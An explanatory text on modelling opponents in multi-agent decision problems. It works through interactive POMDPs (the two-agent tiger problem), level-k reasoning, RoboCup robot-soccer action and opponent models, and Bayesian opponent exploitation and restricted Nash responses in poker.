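In chess both players see the whole board, but often an agent can't see everything that matters. It then has to act on its *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. This kind of decision problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP).

The standard small example is the *tiger problem*. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. After any door opens, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues. An agent that believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left expects 110p − 100 from opening the right-hand door, which equals the −1 from listening when p is 0.9. One growl from the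 left raises p from 0.5 to 0.85, which is still below 0.9. A second raises it to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is then worth 6.7.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses a version with a second agent in front of the same doors. The second agent's choices don't directly affect the first agent's payoffs, but when either agent opens a door, the tiger moves, and whatever the other had learned about its position becomes useless. Each agent also hears a creak or silence, which indicates with 90 per cent accuracy whether the other has opened a door, and which one.

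One could treat the neighbour as noise that moves the tiger now and then. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, object that an agent with a fixed noise rate can't revise its view of the neighbour as they interact. In their *interactive POMDP*, the agent's belief covers pairs (s, m), where s is the state of the world and m is a model of the other agent. A model can be a simple rule, or it can contain the other agent's own belief, payoffs and way of planning. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief μ as follows:

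μ′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ_(s,m) μ(s, m) · Σ_b Pr(b | m) · T(s′ | s, a, b) · O(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(m′ | m, a, b, s′)

The factors follow the agent's steps from left to right. For each possible pair, the agent works out which action b the other agent would take under model m by solving that agent's planning problem. It then predicts how the two actions change the world and weights the result by how well it fits the observation. The last factor covers what the other agent may have learned. The agent can't see the other's observations, so it considers each one the other might have received and updates the belief inside the model to match.

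Suppose that the agent and its neighbour both start with no idea where the tiger is, and that both listen twice. The agent hears two growls from the left, so its belief is 0.97. The neighbour's growls are private, but the agent can calculate that it heard two from the left with probability 0.70, two from the right with probability 0.04, and one of each with probability 0.26. If the neighbour opens a door as soon as its own belief passes 0.9, there is about a 75 per cent chance that it will do so in the next round. Here is what the agent can expect from its last two actions:

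| | Alone | Beside the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right-hand door now, then listen | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Listen once more, then choose the better action | 6.6 | −0.1 |

An agent on its own should listen again. Next to this neighbour it should open the door at once, although its belief about the tiger is the same. If it listened anyway and heard silence, the chance that the neighbour had opened a door would fall to 14 per cent, and most of what it knew about the tiger would still hold. A creak from the right would raise that chance to 98 per cent and leave the agent almost back where it started. (These figures assume that the 10 per cent of misleading sounds split evenly between the two wrong ones.)

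The neighbour may also have a model of the agent, which includes a model of the neighbour, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about the world and level-1 agents, and so on. As a result, two agents at the same level each wrongly take the other to be one level lower. Rational learning has the same difficulty, since a player's beliefs may leave out its actual opponent.

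Planning takes a lot of computation even with a cut-off. With M candidate models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. The candidate models also multiply over time, because each possible observation can lead the other agent to a different belief. In the two-agent tiger problem, an agent can receive six possible observations per round (one of two growls, combined with one of two creaks or silence), which makes 7,776 possible histories after five rounds. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* reduces the computation by tracking a random sample of states and models instead of the full distribution.

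The agent can plan how its actions will change the other agent's beliefs, because those beliefs are part of the state. Some later methods for shaping a learning opponent use the same idea.

### Level-k reasoning

A cheaper approach drops the distribution over the other agent's beliefs and keeps only the levels. In *level-k reasoning*, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed in the 1990s from experiments with human players, a level-0 player follows some simple habit, and a level-k player gives the best response to level k − 1. If a level-0 player of rock-paper-scissors always shows rock, level 1 shows paper, level 2 scissors and level 3 rock again. Level 3 beats level 2 but loses to level 1, so overestimating an opponent can be as costly as underestimating it. (Researchers also use a ladder of this kind, called k-ToM, to test language models.)

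Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, build level-k reasoning into Q-learning, in a paper that they have since extended. By "opponent aware" they mean only that the agent predicts an adversary's actions, and not that it anticipates the adversary's learning. Their *Threatened Markov Decision Process* is a single agent's decision problem in which an adversary's action b also affects the rewards and the next state. The agent has a forecast p(b | s) of that action, and after each step it makes the update

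Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, b) + α · [r + γ · max_a′ Σ_b′ p(b′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′, b′)],

where α is the learning rate. It then averages these values over the forecast to choose its own action, as Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners do in games with a single state. Gallego and colleagues prove that the rule converges if the adversary's policy is fixed.

The levels differ in how the agent forecasts the adversary's actions. A level-1 agent counts the adversary's past actions, as in fictitious play. A level-2 agent keeps a second Q-table for the adversary, updates it with the adversary's rewards, and assumes that the adversary will usually take the action with the highest value. Each further level needs one more table, so computation grows linearly with the level k, rather than exponentially as in an interactive POMDP. The agent must observe the adversary's rewards or guess them, for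 example by assuming that the adversary gains whatever the agent loses.

In one test, the agent chose between two boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. An adversary put the prize in the box that the agent had chosen less often recently. Ordinary Q-learning ended up at about −20 per round. A level-1 agent whose counts gave most weight to about the last five rounds averaged 0, and a level-2 agent earned about 40. The level-2 agent wrongly modelled the adversary as a Q-learner, but its model captured that the adversary was reacting to the agent's choices.

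Misjudging the adversary's level did matter. A level-3 agent exploited a level-2 adversary but failed against a level-1 adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Gallego and colleagues therefore let the agent run several models of the adversary at once. Each time a model predicts the adversary's action correctly, its count goes up by one, and the agent weights the models by their counts. An agent that tracked level-1 and level-2 models this way soon put most of the weight on the correct one.

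The experiments also included a game of chicken in which a player scores 1 for holding firm when the opponent gives way, −2 for giving way, and −4 if both hold firm. A level-2 agent got its preferred outcome against a standard learning algorithm that had exploited the level-1 agent. It did badly against LOQA, a method designed to steer what its opponent learns, because each expected the other to give way and both kept holding firm. The agent with several models recognised that LOQA would not give way, so it gave way itself and scored −2, the best result available. No single level was best against every opponent. However, all these games are small, with at most a few moves to choose from, and the agents could observe everything their opponents did.

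### How accurate a model has to be

*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) measures how a planner's performance changes as its opponent model gets worse. The experiments used Ground War, a simple strategy game where two armies fight over a network of 8 to 10 locations. The opponent followed a short list of rules with adjustable settings. The most important setting was the numerical advantage it required before attacking. Two planners played against it, each with 50 simulations per decision. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds a tree of possible moves and spends more simulations on the promising ones. *Rolling horizon evolution* (RHEA) keeps one plan of up to four actions, changes it at random, and adopts the new version if it scores better in simulation.

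The table gives the percentage of games won against two of the rule-based opponents, in tournaments with 500 games per pairing. The model in the second and fourth rows describes the cautious opponent exactly. Each average covers every agent in that planner's tournament, and the two tournaments had different line-ups, so the averages are comparable only between rows for the same planner.

| Planner | Cautious opponent (attacks at 10 to 1) | Bolder opponent (attacks at 3 to 1) | Tournament average |
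|---|---|---|---|
| RHEA, no model | 53.2 | 62.8 | 57.0 |
| RHEA, model of the cautious opponent | 57.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| MCTS, no model | 49.6 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| MCTS, model of the cautious opponent | 56.6 | 52.2 | 51.3 |
| MCTS, opponent also uses MCTS | 49.0 | 54.0 | 54.5 |

RHEA gained about 4 points with the correct model and lost about 8 with the wrong one. In a separate experiment with 2,000 games per setting, Goodman and Lucas kept the opponent the same and varied the model. When the opponent attacked at 10 to 1, RHEA gained only if its model put the threshold at 9 or 10. With any lower threshold, it did worse than if it had assumed that the opponent would never move. MCTS was far more tolerant of inaccurate models, and every model they tried improved its results against that opponent.

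Across the whole tournament, though, neither planner gained from a fixed opponent model, because most opponents didn't match it. MCTS did best on average when it also used its own search to choose the opponent's moves, as minimax does.

Goodman and Lucas suspected that RHEA suffers more from inaccurate opponent models because it commits to a longer sequence of actions, each depending on further predictions about the opponent. To test this, they shortened its plans to a single action. Moderately wrong models then did no significant harm, but badly wrong ones still made it perform worse than it did with no model, so plan length explains only part of the difference.

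## Robot soccer: instance-based models of actions and of opponents

To score a goal, a soccer robot has to predict where its kick will send the ball and what the other players will do. An agent's environment combines these two parts, the effects of actions (T) and the opponent's policy (π). The rules of chess specify T exactly, but a soccer robot has to learn it, because the same kick rarely sends the ball to the same place twice.

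Researchers have worked on both problems in RoboCup, a robot soccer competition held every year since 1997. For both, they have used *instance-based* models, which store examples and predict from them directly, without fitting a formula. An instance-based *action model* stores the results of the robot's own kicks, and so estimates T. An instance-based *opponent model* stores what another player did in earlier situations, and so estimates π. The arithmetic is similar, but a robot with only an action model can't predict what its opponent will choose.

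### A record of the robot's own kicks

In *Instance-Based Action Models for Fast Action Planning*, Ahmadi and Stone (2008) built an action model for Aibos, four-legged robots that played in one RoboCup league. A single robot had to score on a field of 5.4 by 3.6 metres, sometimes with opponents in the way. The robot had two kicks, and the ball's path depended on which part of the robot hit the ball.

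To collect data, the robot walked up to the ball, grabbed it, noted its own position and kicked. When the ball stopped rolling, a person gave a signal and the robot noted where the ball was. A program then worked out how far the ball had moved along and across the direction of the kick, and added one to the matching cell of a grid. If K[k][x][y] is the number of kicks of type k that moved the ball by x cells along and y cells across, and N[k] is the total number of kicks of that type, the model's estimate is

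P(s′ | s, a) = K[k][x][y] / N[k].

In one of Ahmadi and Stone's examples, 2 of 118 recorded kicks moved the ball to a particular cell, so the probability of the ball landing there is 1.7 per cent.

The usual alternative is a *parametric* model, which summarises the recorded kicks by the average and spread of their distances and angles, and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose a kick veers 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. A bell curve with the same average and spread puts 38 per cent of kicks within 10 degrees of straight ahead, although no kick went there. A grid of counts keeps the two clusters separate.

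Ahmadi and Stone also left the data noisy on purpose. Earlier researchers had placed the ball by hand and tracked it for only one second, to measure the kick alone. But a robot in a match often misjudges its own position, and data recorded under match conditions already includes those errors.

### Planning around robots that block

The planner divides the field into 70 cells. The state s is the cell that holds the ball, and an action a is a type of kick in a particular direction. R(s, a) is the share of recorded kicks that would go straight into the goal from s. The planner then repeats two steps, a procedure known as *value iteration*:

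Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), and V(s) = max_a Q(s, a).

An attempt ends when the ball goes into the goal or out of play, so V(s) estimates the chance of eventually scoring from s. Suppose a direct shot from midfield scores 20 per cent of the time and otherwise goes out. A shorter kick never scores directly, but 80 per cent of the time it reaches a cell from which the robot scores half the time. The shorter kick is worth 0.4 and the shot 0.2, so the robot should choose the shorter kick.

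An opponent on the field changes some of the probabilities, because a recorded kick that would have hit the opponent now ends wherever the ball bounces. Redoing the whole calculation would have been too slow. One round of value iteration took about 2 seconds on the Aibo's processor and the planner used 20 rounds, so a full plan would have taken about 40 seconds, but the robot had to make a decision every 33 milliseconds.

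The robot starts with Q-values that a computer calculated in advance for an empty field. When it sees an opponent, it flags the state-action pairs in which an average kick would reach that opponent, resets their values to zero and recomputes only those, in a single round. All other pairs keep their old values, since an opponent has little effect on kicks far away from it. The update takes about a second, spread over 25 decision cycles, and the robot misses roughly every other decision until it is done.

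The table gives the percentage of simulated attempts that ended in a goal, averaged over 28 trials of 100 attempts each. The last two columns give results for planners that knew the opponents' positions in advance and had unlimited time to compute.

| Setting | Always shoot at goal | Plan, ignoring opponents | Replan on seeing opponents | Full plan, kick records | Full plan, bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
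| Empty field, ball in the centre | 46.2 | 60.5 | – | – | 42.1 |
| Empty field, ball at the upper left | 29.1 | 51.3 | – | – | 39.0 |
| One stationary opponent | 32.0 | 57.4 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 45.2 |
| Two stationary opponents | 21.9 | 46.5 | 54.3 | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| Two moving opponents | 20.6 | 54.1 | 57.3 | – | – |

Replanning came within about a point of the full plan. The bell-curve planner did worse than a planner that used the kick records but ignored the opponents, so in these trials an accurate model of the robot's own kicks helped more than knowing where the opponents stood. From the centre of an empty field, the bell-curve planner did even worse than always shooting.

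The kick records have an advantage in simulation, though, because the simulator generated its kicks from them. The simulation therefore measures how much a planner loses by replacing the true distribution with bell curves, but not how well the records match a real robot's kicks. On a real Aibo with an empty field, the robot scored 10 goals in 50 attempts by always shooting, 15 by planning with bell curves and 18 by planning with the records, though the three-goal gap between the two planners could easily be luck. Against two opponents, it scored 1 goal in 25 attempts by shooting, 4 by planning and 6 by replanning. The methods ranked in the same order as in simulation, but on very few attempts.

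Ahmadi and Stone assume that opponents only block the ball and never kick it or take it. The robot therefore infers no opponent policy and treats each opponent as an obstacle at an observed position. The assumption also lets the robot take many kicks without risk of losing the ball. Against one opponent, the replanning robot needed almost 12 kicks per attempt, compared with fewer than 2 for the robot that always shot, and a real defender would use that time to take the ball. When the two opponents moved 1.5 metres in a random direction after each kick, replanning gained only 3 points over ignoring them, probably because the obstacles had moved by the time of the next kick. To do better against defenders who move with a purpose, the robot would need to predict where they are going.

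### Predicting from similar situations

An instance-based opponent model stores *cases*, each consisting of a situation and the action the opponent took in it. In soccer, a situation might be the positions of the ball and the players. For a new situation, the modeller finds the most similar stored cases and predicts from what the opponent did in them. This approach, called *case-based reasoning*, can give a prediction for a situation that has never occurred before, unlike a plain table of action counts, which covers only the histories it contains.

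Suppose the three nearest cases lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from the current situation, and the opponent passed in the first, shot in the second and passed in the third. Weighting each case by the inverse of its distance gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Passing has 1.25 of the total weight of 1.75, so the model predicts a pass with a probability of about 71 per cent. The modeller may discount old cases, since the opponent may have changed its habits. If the nearest case is old and its weight is cut to a quarter, passing and shooting become equally likely.

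Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, put both weights into one formula. The probability of action a is proportional to

Σ f(age) · max(0, 1 − d/r),

where the sum runs over the past occasions when the opponent chose a. Here d is the distance between the situation then and the situation now, r is a radius beyond which cases don't count, and f is a weight that never increases with age. If there are no cases within the radius, every action is equally likely. With a radius of 4 and no discount for age, the three cases above give a pass a probability of 60 per cent. With a radius of 2, only the nearest case counts and the model is certain of a pass.

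### Inferring actions from their effects

In RoboCup's simulation league, each side has eleven programs. Each program controls one simulated player and sends it a command every tenth of a second, such as a *dash* or a *kick* with a certain power and angle. Players get noisy information about the ball and the other players near them, but never see anyone else's commands. Ledezma, Aler and colleagues point out in *OMBO* that an agent therefore has no list of the opponent's actions on which to train a model.

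Their solution, as Albrecht and Stone describe it, is to train several classifiers on recordings of past games. The first takes two consecutive states of the field and infers which action the player took between them. The second takes the current state and the first classifier's answer, and predicts the player's next action. Others predict the details, such as the power of a kick. An earlier paper, *Predicting opponent actions in the RoboSoccer*, explains why predicting the type of action and predicting its details are separate tasks. A single classifier for both was inaccurate, and with two, the agent at worst knows that a kick is coming but not how hard it will be.

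Gabel and Godehardt's *I Know What You're Doing* recovers the actions without training a classifier, by working backwards from the simulator's published physics. An untouched ball loses 6 per cent of its speed in each step. If a ball was moving forward at 1 metre per step and is now moving forward at 0.94 and sideways at 0.5, the player must have kicked it sideways, and the change in velocity gives the power and angle of the kick.

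Their agent watches an opponent dribble and builds its store of cases from scratch during the game. Each case describes where the ball will be relative to the opponent, and how it will be moving, if the opponent does nothing in the next step. To predict the next command, the agent finds the three nearest cases, takes a majority vote between dash and kick, and averages the power and angle of the cases in the majority.

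Gabel and Godehardt tested the agent on players from five top teams. After 2,000 steps, a third of a match, it had about 1,500 cases and confused dashes with kicks 8 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the team. Always guessing the more common action would have been wrong 19 to 39 per cent of the time. With only 100 cases, the agent already beat that baseline against every team. Kicks were harder to predict than dashes. The agent predicted 65 to 83 per cent of kicks, and its predicted kick angles were off by about 20 degrees on average.

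These results contradict an earlier claim that nobody could predict such low-level commands in a domain as complex as RoboCup. But they cover an easy case, since nobody was trying to take the ball from the dribblers. Gabel and Godehardt also excluded turns, because an undisturbed dribbler hardly ever turns. They expect players under attack to behave differently and to turn more often.

They wanted the predictions for a defender that learns to win the ball through reinforcement learning. They knew the transition function T exactly from the simulator's physics, but not the dribbler's policy π, and in earlier work they had assumed that the dribbler would do nothing. Ahmadi and Stone instead had to learn T from kicks, and assumed what the opponents would do.

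### Coaches that model a whole team

The simulation league also allowed each team a coach, a program that sees the whole field but can send the players only short, infrequent messages. *Planning for Distributed Execution Through Use of Probabilistic Opponent Models* (Riley and Veloso, 2002) presents a coach that plans *set plays*, the moves a team makes when play restarts after a stoppage. Riley and Veloso thought a match was too short to learn a model of the other team from scratch, so they wrote five models in advance and had the coach choose among them.

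In the five models, the opposing players stay where they are, all run towards the ball, all fall back, all push forward, or send only the closest player to the ball. Each model predicts where each opposing player will end up, using a bell-shaped distribution that widens as the play goes on. After each set play, the coach uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the models that predicted the players' final positions well. It then adds 0.1 to every model's probability and rescales them to sum to 1. With five models, none can drop below 6.7 per cent or rise above 73 per cent. The coach can therefore switch models after a single set play if the observed positions are more than 11 times as likely under a different one.

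To plan a set play, the coach starts from a few ready-made ball paths, shifts points on them at random, and keeps the changes that improve the path's score. The score depends on where the ball ends up, whether the team still has it, the number of passes, and the risk of interception by opponents in the positions the model predicts. The opponent models ignore the positions of the coach's own players. Riley and Veloso made this simplification to avoid modelling what the opponents believe about the coach's team, which would introduce nested beliefs.

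Riley and Veloso measured how much the choice of opponent model changed the coach's plans by computing the area between the ball paths of two plans. The median area was 138 for plans made with different models and 116 for distinct plans made with the same model, which differed only because the search was random. The choice of model therefore affected the plans, but not much more than chance did. They saw benefits in games at RoboCup 2000 but ran no controlled comparison in that paper.

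Riley, Veloso and Kaminka then ran a controlled test in *An Empirical Study of Coaching*, with 30 games for each condition and 630 in total. Their coach combined set-play planning with other advice drawn from recordings of past games, such as a formation to copy, rules for passing, and which defender should mark which forward. In three of the four pairings of teams, the full set of advice improved the score difference by far more than chance would explain. In the fourth, no combination of advice helped and several made the team significantly worse.

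Riley and colleagues' coach gave two teams the same formation against the same opponent, and one improved while the other got worse. They concluded that the coach had learned about the opponent but not about the team it was advising. The coach predicts how the opponents will move, but whether its advice works also depends on how the advised team carries it out.

RoboCup ran a competition for coaches from 2001, and at first judged them by how well their teams played against a fixed opponent. *Know Thine Enemy* (Kuhlmann, Knox and Stone, 2006) reports that most entrants wrote their coaches by hand, and that many did well with carefully tuned general tactics and little or no opponent modelling. In 2005 the organisers changed the rules so that coaches earned points for recognising weaknesses. A coach first received recordings of teams with and without each of 15 to 20 weaknesses, such as a badly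 positioned sweeper. It then watched a live game and had to name the five weaknesses that the team on the field was showing.

Kuhlmann and colleagues won that year with a model that uses each player's home position and how strongly the ball attracts the player. For example, a player might have its home at (−10, 10) and follow 10 per cent of the ball's movement along the field and 45 per cent of its movement across it. With the ball at (20, 20), the model expects this player at (−8, 19). The model needs only four numbers per player, or 44 for a whole team. The coach compared the team it was watching with the recordings of each weakness, but in early trials it identified the same weakness in every opponent, because some weaknesses always produced scores up to a hundred times higher than others. Dividing each score by its average over the recorded games fixed this.

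Under the old rules, coaches could do without opponent modelling. The new rules rewarded it, but the competition no longer measured whether it helped a team win, which Nashed and Zilberstein think researchers should measure.

### Starting with a stereotype

Riley and Veloso's hand-written models can be used from the first minute but may all be wrong, while stored cases come from the actual opponent but are few at first. Denzinger and Hamdan combined the two approaches in *Improving Modeling of other Agents using Tentative Stereotypes and Compactification of Observations* (2004). They tested the combination in a pursuit game, in which hunters try to catch a prey on a 30-by-30 grid. A hunter periodically stops to simulate the game and improve its strategy, so it needs a model of how the prey will move.

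The basic model predicts that the prey will do whatever it did in the most similar stored situation, using the newest case if several are equally similar. The extended version also has 15 *stereotypes*, which are complete, ready-made models of a prey. The hunter counts how often each stereotype would have predicted the prey's moves so far and uses the best one. It rechecks this choice regularly and can switch to another. After a trial period, it goes back to the stored cases if no stereotype predicts well enough or if the hunt is going worse than before.

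Denzinger and Hamdan ran ten games of each version of the pursuit game. In six versions, one of the stereotypes matched the prey exactly. The hunters caught it in 39 of 60 games with stored cases alone and in 59 with stereotypes. In six other versions, the only stereotype available was wrong:

| Model of the prey | Games won, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| True model | 54 |
| Stored cases only | 41 |
| Wrong stereotype, never dropped | 23 |
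| Wrong stereotype, with the option to drop it | 45 to 50 |

The last row gives a range because the trial period varied in length. Sticking to a wrong stereotype was much worse than having none, but starting with a wrong one and then dropping it was slightly better than using the stored cases throughout. Denzinger and Hamdan were surprised by this improvement and suggest that a detour may sometimes help. It may also be due to chance, since each version played ten games.

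### Similarity and storage

A case-based model doesn't assume that the opponent is rational, deterministic or one of a known set of types. But it does rely on a measure of similarity, which is an assumption about what the opponent pays attention to. The positions of 22 players and a ball make up 46 coordinates. If they all count equally, a one-metre move by a distant full-back changes the situation as much as a one-metre move by the goalkeeper, even though only the goalkeeper's move matters to a player about to shoot.

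One remedy is to learn the weights. As Albrecht and Stone describe it, Timo Steffens weighted each feature of the situation according to the opponent's goal, using a network that links each sub-goal to the features it depends on. *Similarity-based Opponent Modelling using Imperfect Domain Theories* (Steffens, 2005) added features derived from rough knowledge of soccer, which might include whether a teammate is free to receive a pass. These features made predictions more accurate in simulated soccer, and the modeller did not have to describe situations the same way the opponents did.

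Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compared four similarity measures in a game where two players collect items on an 8 by 8 grid. One measure matched only identical states. A second required only the modelled player's position and the remaining items to be the same, ignoring the observer's position. The other two were graded, counting nearby positions as partly similar. All four agents completed about 86 per cent of their tasks, but the one using the second measure earned the most per step and came fairly close to an agent that knew the other player's true behaviour.

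In a larger version with three players, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that adding a case-based model to the agent's four hand-written models of the other players did not significantly improve its performance. Some of the other players were learners that no hand-written model described, but they had learned to behave much like two of the simple rules already in the agent's set, one of which was to go to the nearest item.

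Storage is the other difficulty, as it is for action counts with a long memory. A case-based model stores only the situations that have occurred, but it has to search them for every prediction, and the search slows down as the record grows. Denzinger and Hamdan tried splitting the stored situations at the median of one coordinate and discarding the half that did not contain the current situation. Their hunters then took less time per step in seven of eight versions of the game and the same time in the eighth. In four versions they caught the prey in fewer steps, presumably because some of the discarded cases had been misleading. In the other four they needed more steps, and in one of these their success rate fell from 40 to 20 per cent because they had discarded cases that they later needed.

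## Poker: inferring a policy when part of the evidence is hidden

In poker, an observer sees every action but often not the cards behind it, whereas in robot soccer an observer sees where the players and the ball are but not the commands behind their movements. A poker player who raises may hold two aces or a weak hand, and if the opponent folds, the raiser's cards are not revealed.

Most of this research uses two-player poker, specifically *heads-up limit Texas hold'em*. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in stages. In each of four betting rounds, the players take turns to *fold* (give up the pot), *call* (match the other's bet) or *raise* by a fixed amount. If nobody folds, both show their cards in a *showdown* and the stronger hand wins. A policy has to cover every *information set*, which consists of everything the player can see at a given moment: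 their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far.

The game has about 10^18 states, so a modeller almost never meets the same situation twice, and a match against a person may last only two or three hundred hands. Luck also hides the differences between players. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measures winnings in *millibets* per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. A player who is 10 millibets per hand stronger than an opponent needs over a million hands to be 95 per cent sure of finishing ahead. The opponent may also play badly for a while to mislead the modeller, then exploit the mistaken model.

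### Two types of bettor

Suppose the opponent is one of two types. The cautious type bets 10 per cent of its weak hands and the loose type bets 60 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type θ after a series of actions:

Pr(θ | actions) ∝ Pr(θ) · Π_t π_θ(action_t),

where Pr(θ) is the belief before play and π_θ is the type's policy. If the two types are equally likely at first, one bet with a weak hand raises the loose type to 86 per cent. After two such bets it stands at 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.1²), or about 97 per cent.

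This calculation assumes that the agent saw the weak cards. Suppose instead that the cards stay hidden, half of all hands are strong, and both types always bet the strong ones. The cautious type then bets 55 per cent of its hands and the loose type 80 per cent. Two bets raise the probability that the opponent is loose to only 68 per cent, and it takes nine bets in a row to reach 97 per cent.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) shows that Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee of correct predictions also holds in games with a changing state that every player can see, as long as the opponent's type stays fixed and is one the agent considers possible.

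If the opponent is neither type, the agent can still become almost certain that it is one of them. For example, the opponent might bet 35 per cent of its weak hands. Each bet multiplies the odds in favour of the loose type by 6, and each weak hand it doesn't bet multiplies them by 0.44. If the agent has seen 100 weak hands and the opponent bet 35 of them, the odds are 22,000 to 1 in favour of the loose type. With 30 bets, they would be 20 to 1 in favour of the cautious type.

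This mistake loses money. Suppose the opponent bets the size of the pot, and the agent holds a hand that beats the opponent's weak hands but loses to the strong ones. Calling wins two pots or loses one, so it is profitable if the opponent is weak more than a third of the time. The loose type is weak on 37.5 per cent of its bets, so the agent calls, expecting to gain 0.125 pots. This opponent is weak on only 26 per cent of its bets, so each call loses 0.22 pots on average.

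The rule fails differently when an opponent switches types. If the opponent sometimes follows a type that always plays A and sometimes one that always plays B, both products fall to zero and the rule gives no answer. Albrecht and colleagues also tried adding the action probabilities instead of multiplying them, which correctly identifies an opponent who splits its time equally between the two types. But if the opponent always plays A and the other candidate type plays A half the time, the sum gives the true type a probability of only two thirds, where the product would have reached certainty. The sum is reliable only when types neither overlap nor randomise, so it is poorly suited to poker, where strategies do both.

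### Bayes' Bluff

An agent can consider every possible policy instead of two types. Southey, Bowling and colleagues did this in *Bayes' Bluff* (2012, first appeared in 2005) for *Leduc hold'em*, a small game they designed for research. It has six cards (two each of three ranks), one private card per player, one shared card and two betting rounds.

They put a separate *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over the possible mixes of fold, call and raise, at each of the opponent's information sets. It works like the imaginary observations in fictitious play, and their version starts with the equivalent of two observations of each action. If the opponent then raises four times and calls once at an information set, the estimated probabilities are 2/11 for folding, 3/11 for calling and 6/11 for raising.

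Simple counting works only if the agent sees the opponent's card. After a fold, the agent has to add up the probability of the observed betting over every card the opponent might have held. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) studies a small game in which the opponent holds either a king or a jack and never shows it. Suppose the agent has no idea how often the opponent bets a jack and starts with an estimate of 50 per cent. Seeing the opponent bet a jack would raise the estimate to 67 per cent. Seeing a bet with a hidden card that is equally likely to be a king or a jack raises it only to 58 per cent.

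The exact calculation becomes expensive as hidden hands accumulate. Southey and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 complete strategies from the Dirichlet distributions before each match and updated only their probabilities. They compared three ways of using the result:

- play the best response to the whole weighted mixture;
- play the best response to the most probable strategy;
- pick a strategy at random according to the probabilities, and play the best response to that one (*Thompson sampling*).

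Over 200 hands, all three won more than Vexbot, a leading program that relied on observed frequencies. But the opponents came from the same distributions as the agent's 1,000 strategies, so the test strongly favoured the agent.

They also played against an equilibrium strategy, which nobody can beat on average. Within 20 hands, one of the 1,000 sampled strategies had nearly all the probability, so the three methods behaved almost identically. The equilibrium strategy was almost certainly not in the sample, so this certainty was false, as it was with the two bettors. Southey and colleagues expected a larger sample to reduce the problem. Vexbot did slightly worse because its frequencies could lead it to conclude that the opponent always had a winning hand. It would then start folding and never see the showdowns that would have corrected it.

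Keeping a separate distribution for each information set is useless in full Texas hold'em, because almost no information set comes up twice. Southey and colleagues instead used an expert-designed distribution with ten parameters, such as how often a player bluffs compared with the theoretical optimum, so observing one bluff changes the prediction for many situations. Over 200 hands, their method did about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match.

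### The case for having no model

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players take turns in each seat. It needs no data about the opponent, and the opponent can't deceive it because it doesn't adapt to them. Libratus, the first program to defeat top professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em (where players choose the size of their bets), relied on an approximate equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a key part of Libratus, a method for refining that equilibrium during play for the rest of the game.

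The alternative can be fragile. Johanson and colleagues built a model of each of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands of its play. They then computed an approximate best response to each model and played the responses against all the programs. The responses are approximate because they grouped similar hands to shrink the game to about 6.5 billion states.

The table shows some of the results in millibets per hand. PsOpti4 is a program that plays close to equilibrium, and A60 and A80 are very weak programs. The "restricted" responses are the compromise described below. The last column is the average over all the opponents, which are the seven programs and the equilibrium strategy.

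| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 36 | 93 | 41 | 56 |
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −231 | −129 |
| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 39 | 9 | 43 |
| Best response to A80 | −312 | −557 | 1,048 | −148 |
| Restricted response to A80 | −7 | 22 | 293 | 46 |

Each best response beat its intended target by far more than the equilibrium strategy did, but lost heavily to most other programs. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, yet the response to S1399 won 75 millibets a hand against S1239, about 30 per cent less than the response designed for S1239 did.

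But the equilibrium strategy gave up a great deal too. It won 93 from A60, while the best response to A60 won 2,170.

### Trusting a model part of the time

A *restricted Nash response* is a strategy for playing an opponent who may follow the model only some of the time. Johanson and colleagues change the game so that with probability p the opponent must follow the model for the hand, and otherwise it may play however it likes. The player can't tell which has happened. The restricted Nash response is the player's strategy in an equilibrium of this game. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

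For example, in matching pennies, suppose the model predicts that the opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time. Always showing heads then earns the matching player 0.2 a round when the model applies, but a free opponent will show tails and win 1. If the model applies with probability p, the strategy is worth 0.2p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 5/6. Below that, the player should stay with the equilibrium.

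In matching pennies the player switches from one extreme to the other, but poker has so many decisions that the player can exploit some weaknesses and ignore others. Johanson and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steeply while the winnings against the model fell only a little. They also proved that no strategy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss does better against the model.

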